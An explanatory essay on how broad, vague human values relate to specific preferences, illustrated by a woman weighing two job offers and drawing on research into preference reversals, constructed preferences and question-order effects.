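# Broad and vague human values, and the room they leave for different preferences

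## What is the difference between a value and a preference?

Human values are lasting commitments, such as honesty, family or the protection of nature, that people use to judge many different choices. Preferences are narrower because they compare specific options, such as an early train and a late one. People often explain a preference by pointing to a value, but the value alone may not be enough to determine the choice. Someone devoted to her family can still wonder whether to move closer to her parents or stay near her children's school. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied how values relate to preferences, and they disagree about whether a value like family fixes the answer to such a question or leaves more than one answer open.

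Suppose a woman named Ruth values both time with her family and useful work, and has two job offers. One is an administrative job at a school near her home, which she thinks is worthwhile but no more than that. It would leave her late afternoons and evenings free. The other is running a vaccination programme, which she is sure would do more good but would take up most of her evenings.

### Values

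A value is a lasting commitment to something as worth promoting, respecting or caring about, and it guides many choices. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) gathers six features of values from earlier theorists. Values are beliefs closely tied to feeling. They refer to desirable goals, apply across situations, and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people. People also order their values by importance, and the relative importance of all the relevant values guides an action. Values differ from narrower things, such as attitudes, because they apply across situations. Honesty, for example, matters in business, sport and school, and with strangers as well as friends.

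Ranking her two values by importance may not solve Ruth's problem. She may put family first without hesitation and still have no idea how many evenings at home a successful vaccination programme is worth. An order of importance doesn't determine how much of one value to give up for another, unless she would refuse to give up any family time for any amount of good work. Schwartz himself describes choice as a matter of trade-offs. In his example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of pleasure, excitement and independence.

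Samuel Scheffler gives four conditions for valuing something, which Kubala (2017) sets out and criticises in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*. On Scheffler's account, someone who values going to the opera believes that it is good or worthy, is prone to certain emotions about it, such as disappointment when the opera house cancels a performance, experiences those emotions as fitting, and treats facts about opera as reasons when deciding what to do. Believing that something is valuable is not enough, since people can judge far more things valuable than they have the time or feeling to value.

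Kubala argues that the belief is not even necessary for valuing something. His character Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time, but gets caught up in the 2008 European Cup while living in Munich. He follows the matches, feels frustrated when Spain scores against Germany, and is not ashamed of any of this. When asked, he still says that football is not a worthy pursuit. If Kubala is right, "worth caring about" has to cover what a person treats as worth caring about, whatever she says when asked. Ruth believes in both her values, so her case does not depend on whether he is right. The durability of valuing matters more for her. Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes valuing as an attitude that grounds dispositions to act and feel which are stable across time and circumstances. Ruth could therefore lean towards the school on Monday and the vaccination programme on Tuesday without ceasing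 to value either family or useful work.

### Preferences

A preference is an attitude that ranks one specific option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that it is subjective: "Ruth prefers the school job" is a claim about Ruth, while "the school job is better" need not be. The same entry separates partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, from total preferences, which take everything into account. Ruth has two clear partial preferences. She prefers the school for family time and the vaccination programme for usefulness. But she lacks a total preference, or at least cannot find one.

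Economists usually assume that total preferences are complete and transitive. If $A \succeq B$ means that a person regards A as at least as good as B, her preferences are *complete* when, for every pair of options, $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$ (if both hold, she is indifferent between them). They are *transitive* when $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$ together imply $A \succeq C$. A utility function assigns every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, and it can represent someone's preferences only if they have both properties. Indifference satisfies completeness, because a person who finds two options exactly equal has still ranked them. Her preferences are incomplete if she has no view about how two options compare.

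The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that there is always some sum she would pay for the next swap. Transitivity still has awkward cases. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each cup has one more grain of sugar than the last. Someone who dislikes sugar may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, because she cannot taste the difference, but still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

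People can more easily do without complete preferences in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who knows she wants A most among five objects does not need to rank the other four. This does not help Ruth, because she has only two options and cannot rank them.

### Revealed preference and invariance

Nobody can observe another person's preferences directly. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. By this definition, if Ruth signs the school's contract, the school job is at least as good for her as the other job, whether she ranked the two beforehand or tossed a coin.

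In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) writes that fields such as social choice, welfare economics and recommender systems treat revealed preferences as a guide to what benefits people. He thinks the habit is hard to break because choice data are simple and apply to everything. He would rather work from values, which he understands as policies of attention.

Theories of rational choice also require invariance, which Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, divides into two kinds. One is *description invariance*, which means that a preference does not depend on how the options are described. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Another version described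 the same outcomes as lives saved. Anyone whose preferences meet the requirement ranks the two programmes the same way in both versions.

*Procedure invariance* means that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference. Slovic compares it to weighing two objects, where the same one comes out heavier whether they are compared on a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale. Likewise, a person who would choose one option over another should also put a higher price on it. In practice, people's answers often change with the wording and the method. A faulty method could explain this, as a faulty scale could explain conflicting weights, but the person may also have had no ranking to measure.

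### The three umpires

Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler told a story about this in 1990, which Slovic quotes at the start of his review. Three baseball umpires discuss how they make their calls. The first says, "I call them as I see them." The second says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Each umpire stands for a view of value. In the first view, people have values much as they have a body temperature, and perceive and report them as best they can, perhaps with some bias. In the second, people know their values and preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. In the third, people commonly construct them while choosing or answering. A preference formed this way is called a *constructed preference*. Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the third view best, and Slovic agrees, at least for choices that are important, complex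 and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In such cases, he writes, people do not simply read their preferences off a "master list".

Tversky and Thaler discuss values and preferences together, but their third umpire's view, that neither exists until people are asked about them, is much more convincing for preferences. Ruth may well not have ranked these two jobs until the offers arrived, but that doesn't mean she didn't care about her family before then.

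The word "constructed" is also ambiguous. The review article *Values and preferences* (2011) separates two meanings: a constructed preference may be one that changes with the context, or one that the person calculates while she decides. In the second sense, there can still have been a right answer all along. Most people have to work out 347 times 29, but they aren't making up the answer. So even if Ruth forms her preference the night before she has to reply, her values could already have determined which preference she ought to arrive at.

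### Vague values and broad values

On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is vague if it has borderline cases that no inquiry could settle. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more precisely would not change that. Similarly, a value is *vague* if it has borderline cases in which nothing settles whether or how far someone has met it. For example, nothing settles whether Ruth is spending time with her family when she answers e-mail at the dinner table. If "family" were merely ambiguous between her household and all her relatives, she could clear that up by saying which she meant, but this would not settle whether the time at dinner counts.

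According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a word can be vague about the threshold for applying it, and also about which features count towards it and how much each one counts. Ruth's value is vague in both ways, because nothing settles how many hours are enough, or how much an hour of helping with homework counts compared with an hour of play.

A value is *broad* if a person can realise it in many different ways. People often call this "vague" too, but a word can be broad without being vague, as Fine (1975) shows in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* with invented words for numbers. Suppose that a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and that there are no other rules. The word is vague because 13, 14 and 15 are borderline cases. If instead a number is nice exactly when it is greater than 15, there are no borderline cases, but the word is still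 broad because infinitely many numbers qualify.

A value can also be broad without being vague, or the reverse. A man committed to giving a tenth of his income each year to registered charities has a broad value that is hardly vague. He can satisfy it in thousands of ways, and his accounts and the register will show whether he has. A woman committed to keeping her late father's workshop exactly as he left it has a vague value that is not broad. She has only one arrangement to preserve, but if she replaces a rotten bench with an identical one, there may be no definite answer to whether the workshop is still as he left it. Honesty, family and nature are both vague and broad.

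Breadth is often useful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a girl who says she wants a toy rather than clothes narrows down the acceptable presents without naming one, so her present can still be a surprise.

*Leeway* is the range of specific preferences that a person's values permit without requiring any one of them. The breadth of the charitable man's value is enough to give him leeway among charities, and vagueness adds some in borderline cases. Ruth may also have leeway because her two values favour different jobs and perhaps nothing fixes how much each should weigh. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that reasons do not come with weights already attached, and that people assign the weights as they decide. Leeway still has limits. If a third employer offered Ruth pointless work with long hours, both of her values would count against it however she weighed them.

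### One right answer or several

The thesis here is that Ruth's values may permit either choice. On this view, she could take the school job now, or she could have taken the vaccination programme if the offers had come in a different year or after a different conversation, without betraying her family or her belief in useful work. The rival thesis is that her values, properly understood, contain one right answer, and that if she cannot see it, she lacks knowledge or hasn't reflected enough.

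Economics more or less supports the rival view. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) write in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* that the discipline is distinguished by its belief that stable, well-defined preferences lie behind most behaviour. Someone with a complete set of such preferences already ranks one of the two jobs above the other or ranks them exactly equal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies incomplete preferences in a way that helps to place the two theses. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, and typically exist because the person has not yet thought or learned enough. The rival thesis describes Ruth this way. Other gaps have several possible resolutions, and it is undetermined which one the person will reach. Still other gaps cannot be closed by anyone, as when someone cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed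 or the giant panda extinct. The thesis that Ruth has leeway fits gaps with several possible resolutions most naturally. It can also accommodate a gap that never closes, since, as the philosopher Isaac Levi observed, people can stop deliberating and act with their conflicts unresolved.

An observer would find the theses hard to tell apart, because under both we would expect Ruth to hesitate, and she might choose differently on different days. That variation is leeway under one thesis and error under the other. The theses differ on what more thought could do for her. If her values contain one right answer, further reflection that goes well brings her closer to it. If they permit either job, two equally careful and well-informed versions of Ruth could choose different jobs without either making a mistake.

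## How much do preferences depend on the way people are asked?

Suppose a friend is helping Ruth decide between the school and the vaccination programme. He could ask which job she would take, or what salary the school would have to pay for her to find the two jobs equally attractive. If she already ranks the jobs, her answers should agree. For example, if she names a figure above the school's actual offer, she should also choose the vaccination programme. This agreement is called procedure invariance, and psychologists have run many experiments to test it since the late 1960s. The two rankings often differ, and in directions that the psychologists predicted.

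### The bets at the Four Queens

The best-known experiments used gambles. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people who chose one bet over another often put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. The participants were college students playing for small or imaginary sums, so Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested whether gamblers risking their own money would do the same. For ten weeks they ran the game at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and a roulette wheel. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) analysed 53 complete games by 44 players, including a sheep rancher, an Air Force pilot and seven people who worked as dealers in the city.

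One pair of bets looked like this:

- The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets pay an average of 9 chips a play. The safer bet's average is (11 × 12 − 1 × 24)/12 = 9, and the long shot's is (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 = 9.

In the first half of the game, the player chose one bet from each pair and played it. In the second half, he saw the same bets one at a time. He now owned the bet on the screen and named the lowest price he would sell it for. The dealer then spun the wheel to generate an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, the player sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, he played it. His price affected whether he sold but not how much he got, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating. For example, a player who would be content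 with 9 chips but asked for 15 would miss an offer of 12.

For the pair above, Slovic reports that players chose the two bets about equally often, but gave the long shot the higher price 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher, a combination psychologists call a *preference reversal*. Across all the favourable pairs, players chose the safer bet 229 times and priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases, or 81%. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher in only 25 of 255 cases. If carelessness alone had caused the reversals, the two kinds should have been more evenly split.

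Lichtenstein and Slovic had evidence against the idea that players asked high prices just because they enjoyed gambling and wanted to keep their bets. Half of the bets in the game lost money on average. Each was the mirror image of a favourable bet, so the long shot now carried a small chance of a large loss. Players who wanted to gamble would still overprice it. But of the 112 times that players chose this long shot over its partner, they put a lower price on it 85 times, as if they gave more weight to the size of the possible loss when they had to name a number. This half of the evidence is less complete, since the analysis had to leave out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly because the player had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

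The stakes were also lower than the setting suggests. According to the original report, players chose how much their chips were worth, and in 32 of the 53 games they chose five cents. Slovic's later review instead says each chip was worth 25 cents. Nobody played for one-dollar or five-dollar chips. Players could still lose real money (the largest loss was $82.75), and a complete game took between one and four hours, which suggests that they were paying attention.

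Someone who acts on both of his answers can become a money pump, like the stamp collector. Suppose he prefers the safer bet to the long shot, but prices the long shot at 15 chips and the safer bet at 9. The dealer sells him the long shot for 15, lets him exchange it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 9. He ends up six chips poorer, with no bet. In the 1971 experiments, some people kept to their answers even when this happened to them.

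Economists saw that the effect threatened their theory and tried hard to eliminate it. David Grether and Charles Plott designed a study in 1979 "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including that participants might have behaved oddly because psychologists ran the sessions. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Three years later another economist, Robert Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of each participant and raised the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals, but still a substantial number.

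### Circular preferences or unequal questions

A reversal could mean that people's preferences run in a circle, which would violate transitivity. It could also mean that asking for a price and asking for a choice are not equivalent, which would violate procedure invariance. To see how the two possibilities are connected, let H be the safer bet, L the long shot, and $C_H$ and $C_L$ the prices that a person puts on them. If a stated price really is the sum that she finds exactly as good as the bet, a reversal commits her to

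$$C_H \sim H \succ L \sim C_L \succ C_H,$$

where $\sim$ means that she is indifferent and $\succ$ that she prefers the first to the second. The chain ends where it began. So either she does have circular preferences, or one of the indifferences is false and her price isn't what the bet is worth to her when she chooses.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by adding a sum of cash as a third option. Participants priced both bets, chose between them, and chose between each bet and the cash. The analysis used cases in which the cash lay between the person's two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $8. If the cash is $6, her choices between it and each bet show which explanation fits her reversal.

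| $6 or the long shot? | $6 or the safer bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $6 | Circular preferences |
| $6 | $6 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet |
| $6 | Safer bet | She did both |

In the second row, for instance, she says that the long shot is worth $8 to her and then gives it up for $6. Her three choices are consistent with one another, ranking the cash first, the safer bet second and the long shot last, but the $8 price doesn't fit that ranking.

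Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, as in earlier studies. Of those reversals, 10% were circular and 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of them. This weakened the case of economists who had explained reversals by dropping transitivity from their theories, since very few of the reversals needed that explanation. Participants' choices mostly followed a consistent ranking, but their prices implied a different one.

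"Overpricing" is a slightly loaded word. It means that the price is too high compared with what the person's choices imply, but Slovic warns that this doesn't make the choices her true preferences. One could equally treat the price as the standard and say that people underrate long shots when they choose.

### Why prices favour the long shot

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman explain the reversals by *compatibility*, the hypothesis that a feature of an option counts for more when it is expressed in the same terms as the answer. A price and a prize are both sums of money, so a person pricing a bet can start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds. People tend to adjust too little, which leaves the price close to the prize. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. Engineers know a similar effect from kitchen stoves, where four burners in a square are easier to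 control with knobs in a square than with knobs in a row.

If preference reversals happen because the prizes and the prices are both in money, as the compatibility hypothesis holds, they should be rarer when the prizes are something else. In one study, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were a week's pass to the local cinemas or a dinner for two instead of cash. The remaining reversals suggest that compatibility is only part of the explanation.

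Reversals should also occur without risk, as long as one feature of the options is a sum of money. Tversky and his colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When choosing between them, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked what immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75% put a higher price on the later one. More than half of the participants reversed their preference. Another team used a computer to record what people looked at. Those who reversed spent a greater share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who didn't reverse showed little difference.

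### Lives, air and money

A player's attitude to 79 chips has little to do with his values. The highway safety problem, which Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic published in 1988, involves values more directly. In it, about 600 people die each year in traffic accidents in Israel, and the ministry of transportation is considering two programmes. Programme X would bring the number down to 500 and cost $55 million a year. Programme Y would bring it down to 570 and cost $12 million.

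Of the people who chose between the programmes, 67% favoured X. Other groups did a *matching* task: they saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing, and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. A person's answer implies a choice. If the cost of X is missing and she writes $40 million, then its actual cost of $55 million is more than X is worth to her, so she should choose Y. The answers implied that only 4% favoured X.

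Programme X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 a life. Two-thirds of the people who chose between the programmes treated a life as worth at least that much, while nearly everyone who filled in a number treated it as worth less. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves. But if the groups were otherwise alike, the gap of 63 percentage points means that at least 63% of people would favour different programmes depending on the method.

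Compatibility does not explain this very well, because lives and dollars are both numbers and people sometimes had to fill in one and sometimes the other. The 1988 paper proposed a *prominence* effect, in which the more important feature weighs more heavily in choice than in matching. People choose by finding a good reason, and "lives matter more than money" is easy to defend to themselves and others. Matching requires a rate of exchange between lives and money, which that reason doesn't supply. Slovic had found a hint of this in 1975. He had participants make pairs of options equally attractive, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, and then asked them in a later session to choose from the pairs. They tended to choose the option that was better on the more important feature, even though they had made the two equal themselves.

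These results give no evidence that people changed their minds about whether lives matter more than money. Both groups could have agreed on which matters more and still disagreed about how much money saving a life is worth. If Ruth puts family first, prominence predicts that she will lean towards the school when her friend asks her to choose, and less so when he asks how many evenings at home would balance the good the vaccination programme would do.

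Julie Irwin and three colleagues used the same idea in 1993 to predict reversals about the environment. Their participants chose between better air quality and a better computer, and put a cash value on each. People tended to choose the cleaner air, for which there are nobler reasons, but to put the higher value on the computer, which is the kind of thing that normally has a price. This reversal occurred in 41% of respondents. Daniel Kahneman and Ilana Ritov also found reversals between choices and payments for environmental projects, though with a somewhat different pattern.

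These results matter in practice because economists have long put a price on wetlands, clean water and wildlife by asking people what they would pay for them, a method called *contingent valuation*. A government that relied on the prices people gave would buy the computers, even though people favored cleaner air when asked to choose between the two. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who design such surveys should act as architects, who help respondents build a figure they can defend, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover an existing one. They would do this by taking respondents through each thing at stake and how much it should count.

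### The order of the questions

An earlier question can change people's answers even when the wording and answer format stay the same. In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news home. Stark and colleagues recount that 37% said yes when this question came first, compared with 73% of another group who had first been asked about letting American reporters into Communist countries. The 36-point difference implies that more than a third of Americans would have answered differently if the questions had come in the other order.

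The usual explanation is that people feel they should be even-handed. Someone who has just said that American reporters should be free to work in Russia feels uncomfortable about refusing the same freedom to Russians. Similarly, people asked first about Communist reporters become less willing to demand access for Americans. Later American survey data support the explanation, because this second effect appeared only among people who had opposed admitting the Communist reporters, and not among those who had been happy to admit them and so had no unfairness to correct.

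*Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement* gives a more general account. People hold many beliefs that bear on a subject like abortion or welfare spending, but when an interviewer calls, they recall only a sample of them. The sample overrepresents the beliefs that are easiest to recall at that moment, and earlier questions affect which beliefs those are.

It is hard to say which of the two orders better measures what Americans thought in 1948. In one order, many may have forgotten about fairness. In the other, the interviewer reminded them of fairness but not of opposing concerns, such as the risk of espionage. A respondent who cared about both fairness and security could have found either answer reasonable. She could also have had a settled view about how much each should count, but not thought of it in the few seconds she had to answer.

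### Markets, memory and practice

Some experiments reduced or eliminated the reversals. Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether a few years later, put people in markets where they traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. According to Slovic, this eliminated the effect. Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether made it less common. A market alone is not enough, since reversals had persisted in an earlier experiment where Knez and Smith let people trade their bets.

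This gives some support to the view that preferences are stable. The first few answers may have been clumsy, and practice may have taught people to report what they had wanted from the start. But a trader who loses money whenever his price and his choice disagree will learn to make them agree, and he can do so by changing either one. His eventual consistency doesn't show that he had that ranking when he began. Also, few people get to practise important decisions like Ruth's, with a penalty for each inconsistency and another try a minute later.

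Other effects fade without any penalty. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues gave 28 students a choice much like Ruth's between two imaginary jobs. One offered a short commute and a private office, and the other a higher salary and more holiday. The students rated each feature before they knew about the offers, when they had chosen, and a week later. By the time they chose, they saw the chosen job's attractions as better and its drawbacks as less serious, and the opposite for the job they rejected. After a week, the ratings were back to about where they started.

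In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shift disappeared within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups. For one of the pairs, the average score in favour of the chosen job rose from 0.84 before the decision to 1.56 at the decision, then fell to 1.01 ten minutes later. Simon and colleagues think that people exaggerate the difference between two close options so that they can decide with confidence, and no longer need the exaggeration afterwards.

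The students' choices already fitted their first ratings, so the shifts strengthened an existing preference rather than reversing it, which is much less dramatic than the casino results. The recovery was also less consistent than the title suggests. In the first experiment, the students rated how much each feature mattered on a scale from 0 to 8. For the features on which their chosen job was worse, the average fell from 5.7 to about 4.6 and was still only about 4.8 a week later. With so few students and no real jobs at stake, neither the fading nor this exception deserves much weight. Simon and colleagues expect that the changes could last when people keep returning to a decision, as someone might who regrets buying a car every time she fills the tank.

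Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, asked what makes preferences become stable. They used unpleasant noises because they wanted something that nobody already had preferences about. The 84 students in their first study could earn more points by putting up with louder or longer sounds. One group began by reading descriptions of the sounds, and another by hearing them. A third group began with easy choices, where two identical noises earned different numbers of points, and a fourth with hard choices, where the worse noise earned more points. Everyone then made 45 hard choices and rated the sounds, so that Hoeffler and Ariely could count how often each person's choices conflicted with their final ratings.

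Three of the groups became more consistent over the 45 choices. Those who had started with hard choices showed no significant trend, which fits the idea that they had already done their learning. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing real trade-offs stabilises preferences fastest. The support for this is modest, because the planned comparisons found no significant differences between groups in the total number of conflicts. The finding about confidence was much clearer. Students who had started with easy choices felt surest of their preferences and those who had started with hard ones felt least sure, so people can feel certain of preferences they have never had to test.

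In a second study, 182 students considered products such as microwaves and bicycles. Those who had first chosen between two products gave narrower ranges for how much each feature should count, although the difference was borderline and the students were estimating an average student's weights, not their own. If choosing does help to fix the weights, a stable preference may result from earlier choices. Ruth could take the school job, get used to valuing evenings at home above a larger good done elsewhere, and be firm in that preference ten years later. Her firmness would then be little evidence of whether her values favoured the school when the offers came.

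### Context, calculation and error

*Values and preferences* gives "constructed" two meanings that help to sort this evidence. According to the review, all preferences are constructed in the sense that they change with context, because context affects people's goals and nearly everything else about how they choose. Many are also constructed in the sense that people calculate them, to some degree, when they choose. That degree depends on a person's goals, experience and cognitive limits.

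A preference can depend on context without being calculated on the spot, and the reverse is also possible. A careful shopper who works out the price per kilo of every brand of rice calculates her preference afresh each time, but reaches the same result in any shop. A man who wants soup in January and salad in July has a preference that depends on context, though he doesn't calculate it. The reversals and the reporter survey are direct evidence that preferences depend on context. Evidence for calculation has to come from the process itself, such as where people look and how long they take. Hoeffler and Ariely's work suggests that experience can reduce both calculation and sensitivity to context, since their students became quicker and more consistent.

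The fact that someone's preferences depend on the question and are made up on the spot is not enough to show that her values are vague or leave her any leeway. People guessing how many beans are in a jar will probably guess higher if they are first asked whether there are more than a thousand than if they are first asked whether there are more than fifty. They make up their guesses on the spot, and the question affects them, but the jar contains a definite number of beans. An unstable preference might likewise be a poor estimate of something definite, namely what the person's values support.

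Ordinary error can make people's answers quite unstable. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, repeated the standard experiment with bets and timed the choices. Choices that were part of a reversal took significantly longer than the others, as one would expect if people found the two bets nearly equal and struggled to choose. They attribute the results to noisy evaluations combined with overpricing. In their work on reversals, Loomes and Pogrebna also treat preferences as probabilistic, so that a person offered the same pair of bets twice may choose differently. Noise alone can't explain why casino players reversed so much more often in one direction, but noise combined with a systematic bias might, and neither requires the players' values to be vague.

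Inattention can do the same. A respondent in 1948 who forgot about fairness until the interviewer brought it up may still have had a definite view of how much it mattered. In 1972 Lichtenstein and Slovic interpreted their casino results in a similar way, writing that the strain of combining different kinds of information can push people into shortcuts that "do an injustice" to their "underlying system of values". By 1995 Slovic took the same reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences as they answer. The casino data fit both interpretations. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether the instability remains after people have noticed the conflict between their answers, remembered what they had left out, and thought again.

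## How does a broad value become a specific preference?

Nobody can have a preference ready for every choice they might face. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff (2006) writes that people have to infer specific preferences from more basic values, looking for cues in a world that may be "indifferent, helpful, or manipulative".

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had set out the idea in a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* It contrasts two assumptions that a researcher can make about the people she questions. One is that they have *articulated values*, which are much the same as ready-made preferences. They already have an answer to whatever she asks, so she only has to word the question clearly and write the answer down. The other is that they have only *basic values*, with answers ready for familiar questions, and must derive the rest from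 a few general commitments.

Each assumption fits some questions. People are likely to have articulated values about things they know well, care about and have discussed, especially when the options differ in only a few ways. Ruth can say at once whether she would miss her daughter's birthday for a staff meeting, but she has never had to compare a thousand vaccinated strangers with two hundred evenings at home. If a researcher asks for that comparison as if she had already made it, she may well give a number, but it may not match anything she thought before. Conversely, someone who insists on helping Ruth think through the birthday question may talk her out of a view she already held.

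### From family to a job offer

Ruth might come to prefer one of the two jobs like this. Her sister rings about a holiday, and Ruth thinks of her family. She then has to interpret that value, because caring for her family could mean being at home every evening, being there when someone is ill, or showing her children what a useful life looks like. She weighs it against her belief in useful work and ranks one job above the other. Real deliberation is messier. A tentative ranking can lead her to reinterpret a value, and people tend to exaggerate the attractions of the option they are about to choose, as the students with the imaginary jobs did.

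A value affects behaviour only when something activates it, according to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of experiments that tried to change people's values. Even a song can activate a value, they write, and a value can be activated even if the person doesn't consider it important. In one experiment they reviewed, students were more likely to cooperate in a virtual game after the experimenters had brought concern for others to mind, and more likely to compete after thoughts of personal success.

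Interpretation matters because the name of a value can cover many different things. Schwartz's theory, for example, includes a value called security. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) described it to some participants as "Clean, national security, social order". Someone who cares a lot about cleanliness but little about national security could rank security high or low, depending on which of these they had in mind.

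### Where the leeway comes in

Suppose Ruth's mother has dementia and asks most evenings when her husband, who died six years ago, will be home. Ruth values honesty and also wants to spare her mother pain. Her situation shows four ways a person's values can leave more than one preference permissible.

A broad value can have borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. If Ruth answers "He's not here just now", she says nothing false, but her mother will go on believing that he is alive. There may be no fact about whether this answer is honest, in which case Ruth's commitment to honesty neither requires her to avoid it nor clearly permits it.

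Ruth also has leeway when a value clearly applies but she can act on it in several ways. She could tell her mother gently that he has died, get out the photographs from the funeral, or ask her sister to explain. All three are honest, so honesty alone gives her no reason to prefer one.

Telling the truth will make Ruth's mother grieve for an hour. Even if Ruth puts honesty first, she may never have decided how much weight to give it against the distress it causes.

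Finally, Ruth may never have considered a case like this. She grew up learning to be honest with people who would remember what she told them, but her mother hears of the death as if for the first time whenever she is told. Telling her is clearly honest in the ordinary sense of the word. But it is unsettled whether Ruth's commitment to honesty extends to someone in her mother's condition, and she may have to decide that now because she has no earlier answer to recall.

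Not knowing the facts does not give Ruth leeway. If she doesn't know whether her mother stays upset after forgetting the news, finding out could settle what she should do without changing what her values permit. She may find it hard to tell whether she is missing facts or her values leave the choice open, because both feel like not knowing what to do.

### What comes to mind first

According to query theory, the order of a person's thoughts can affect her preference. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed the theory to explain why people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. In *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), they proposed that people ask themselves a series of questions, one at a time, and recall more in answer to the earlier ones. Someone selling a mug first asks herself what is good about having it, while a buyer first asks what is good about keeping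 the money.

The later questions get poorer answers partly because recalling one thing makes it harder to recall its competitors. Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory* gives the example of a man who has just moved house and has almost recalled his new telephone number. The person taking his newspaper order then reads out his old number to check it, and he can no longer recall the new one.

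To test this, the researchers had people list their thoughts while deciding on a price. They scored the order of each list with

$$S = \frac{2(M_d - M_i)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of thoughts, $M_i$ is the median position of those that increase the object's value to the person, and $M_d$ is the median position of those that decrease it. If someone lists two points in favour of the mug and then two against, $M_i$ is 1.5, $M_d$ is 3.5, and the score is 1. The reverse order scores −1. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. So buyers also tended to begin with the mug's good points, which fits the theory less neatly than if they had started with its drawbacks, but the difference is in the predicted direction. The better evidence comes from changing the order. When the experimenters told people to start with the question they would normally have left until later, the gap between selling and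 buying prices shrank or disappeared.

Weber and Johnson think that most tasks suggest an order in which to consider things. People look for merits when choosing something to take and for faults when choosing something to reject. If Ruth's friend asks which job she would take, she may think first of the children the vaccination programme would protect. If he asks which one she would turn down, she may think first of the evenings she would lose to it. She could then take a job with large attractions and large drawbacks when asked the first question and turn it down when asked the second, even though her values are the same throughout.

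They also rely on experiments in which people reacted to cues without noticing them, such as one where participants walked more slowly after reading words about old age. Other researchers have failed to repeat that result, so the experiments that changed the order of people's thoughts deserve more weight.

If the order in which Ruth thinks of things changes her preference, that is no better evidence of leeway than a preference reversal is, because her first thoughts might make her forget something that would have decided the matter.

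### Stable values, variable uses

People's general values are fairly stable, so changes in those values don't easily explain why their preferences vary. Russo and colleagues report that the largest natural changes come in adolescence, and that stability is moderate to high from young adulthood onwards, with some shifts when people start university, become parents or migrate. Experimenters can raise the importance people give to a value, but it is unclear how long this lasts, because only two of the 25 experiments in the review measured values again weeks or months later.

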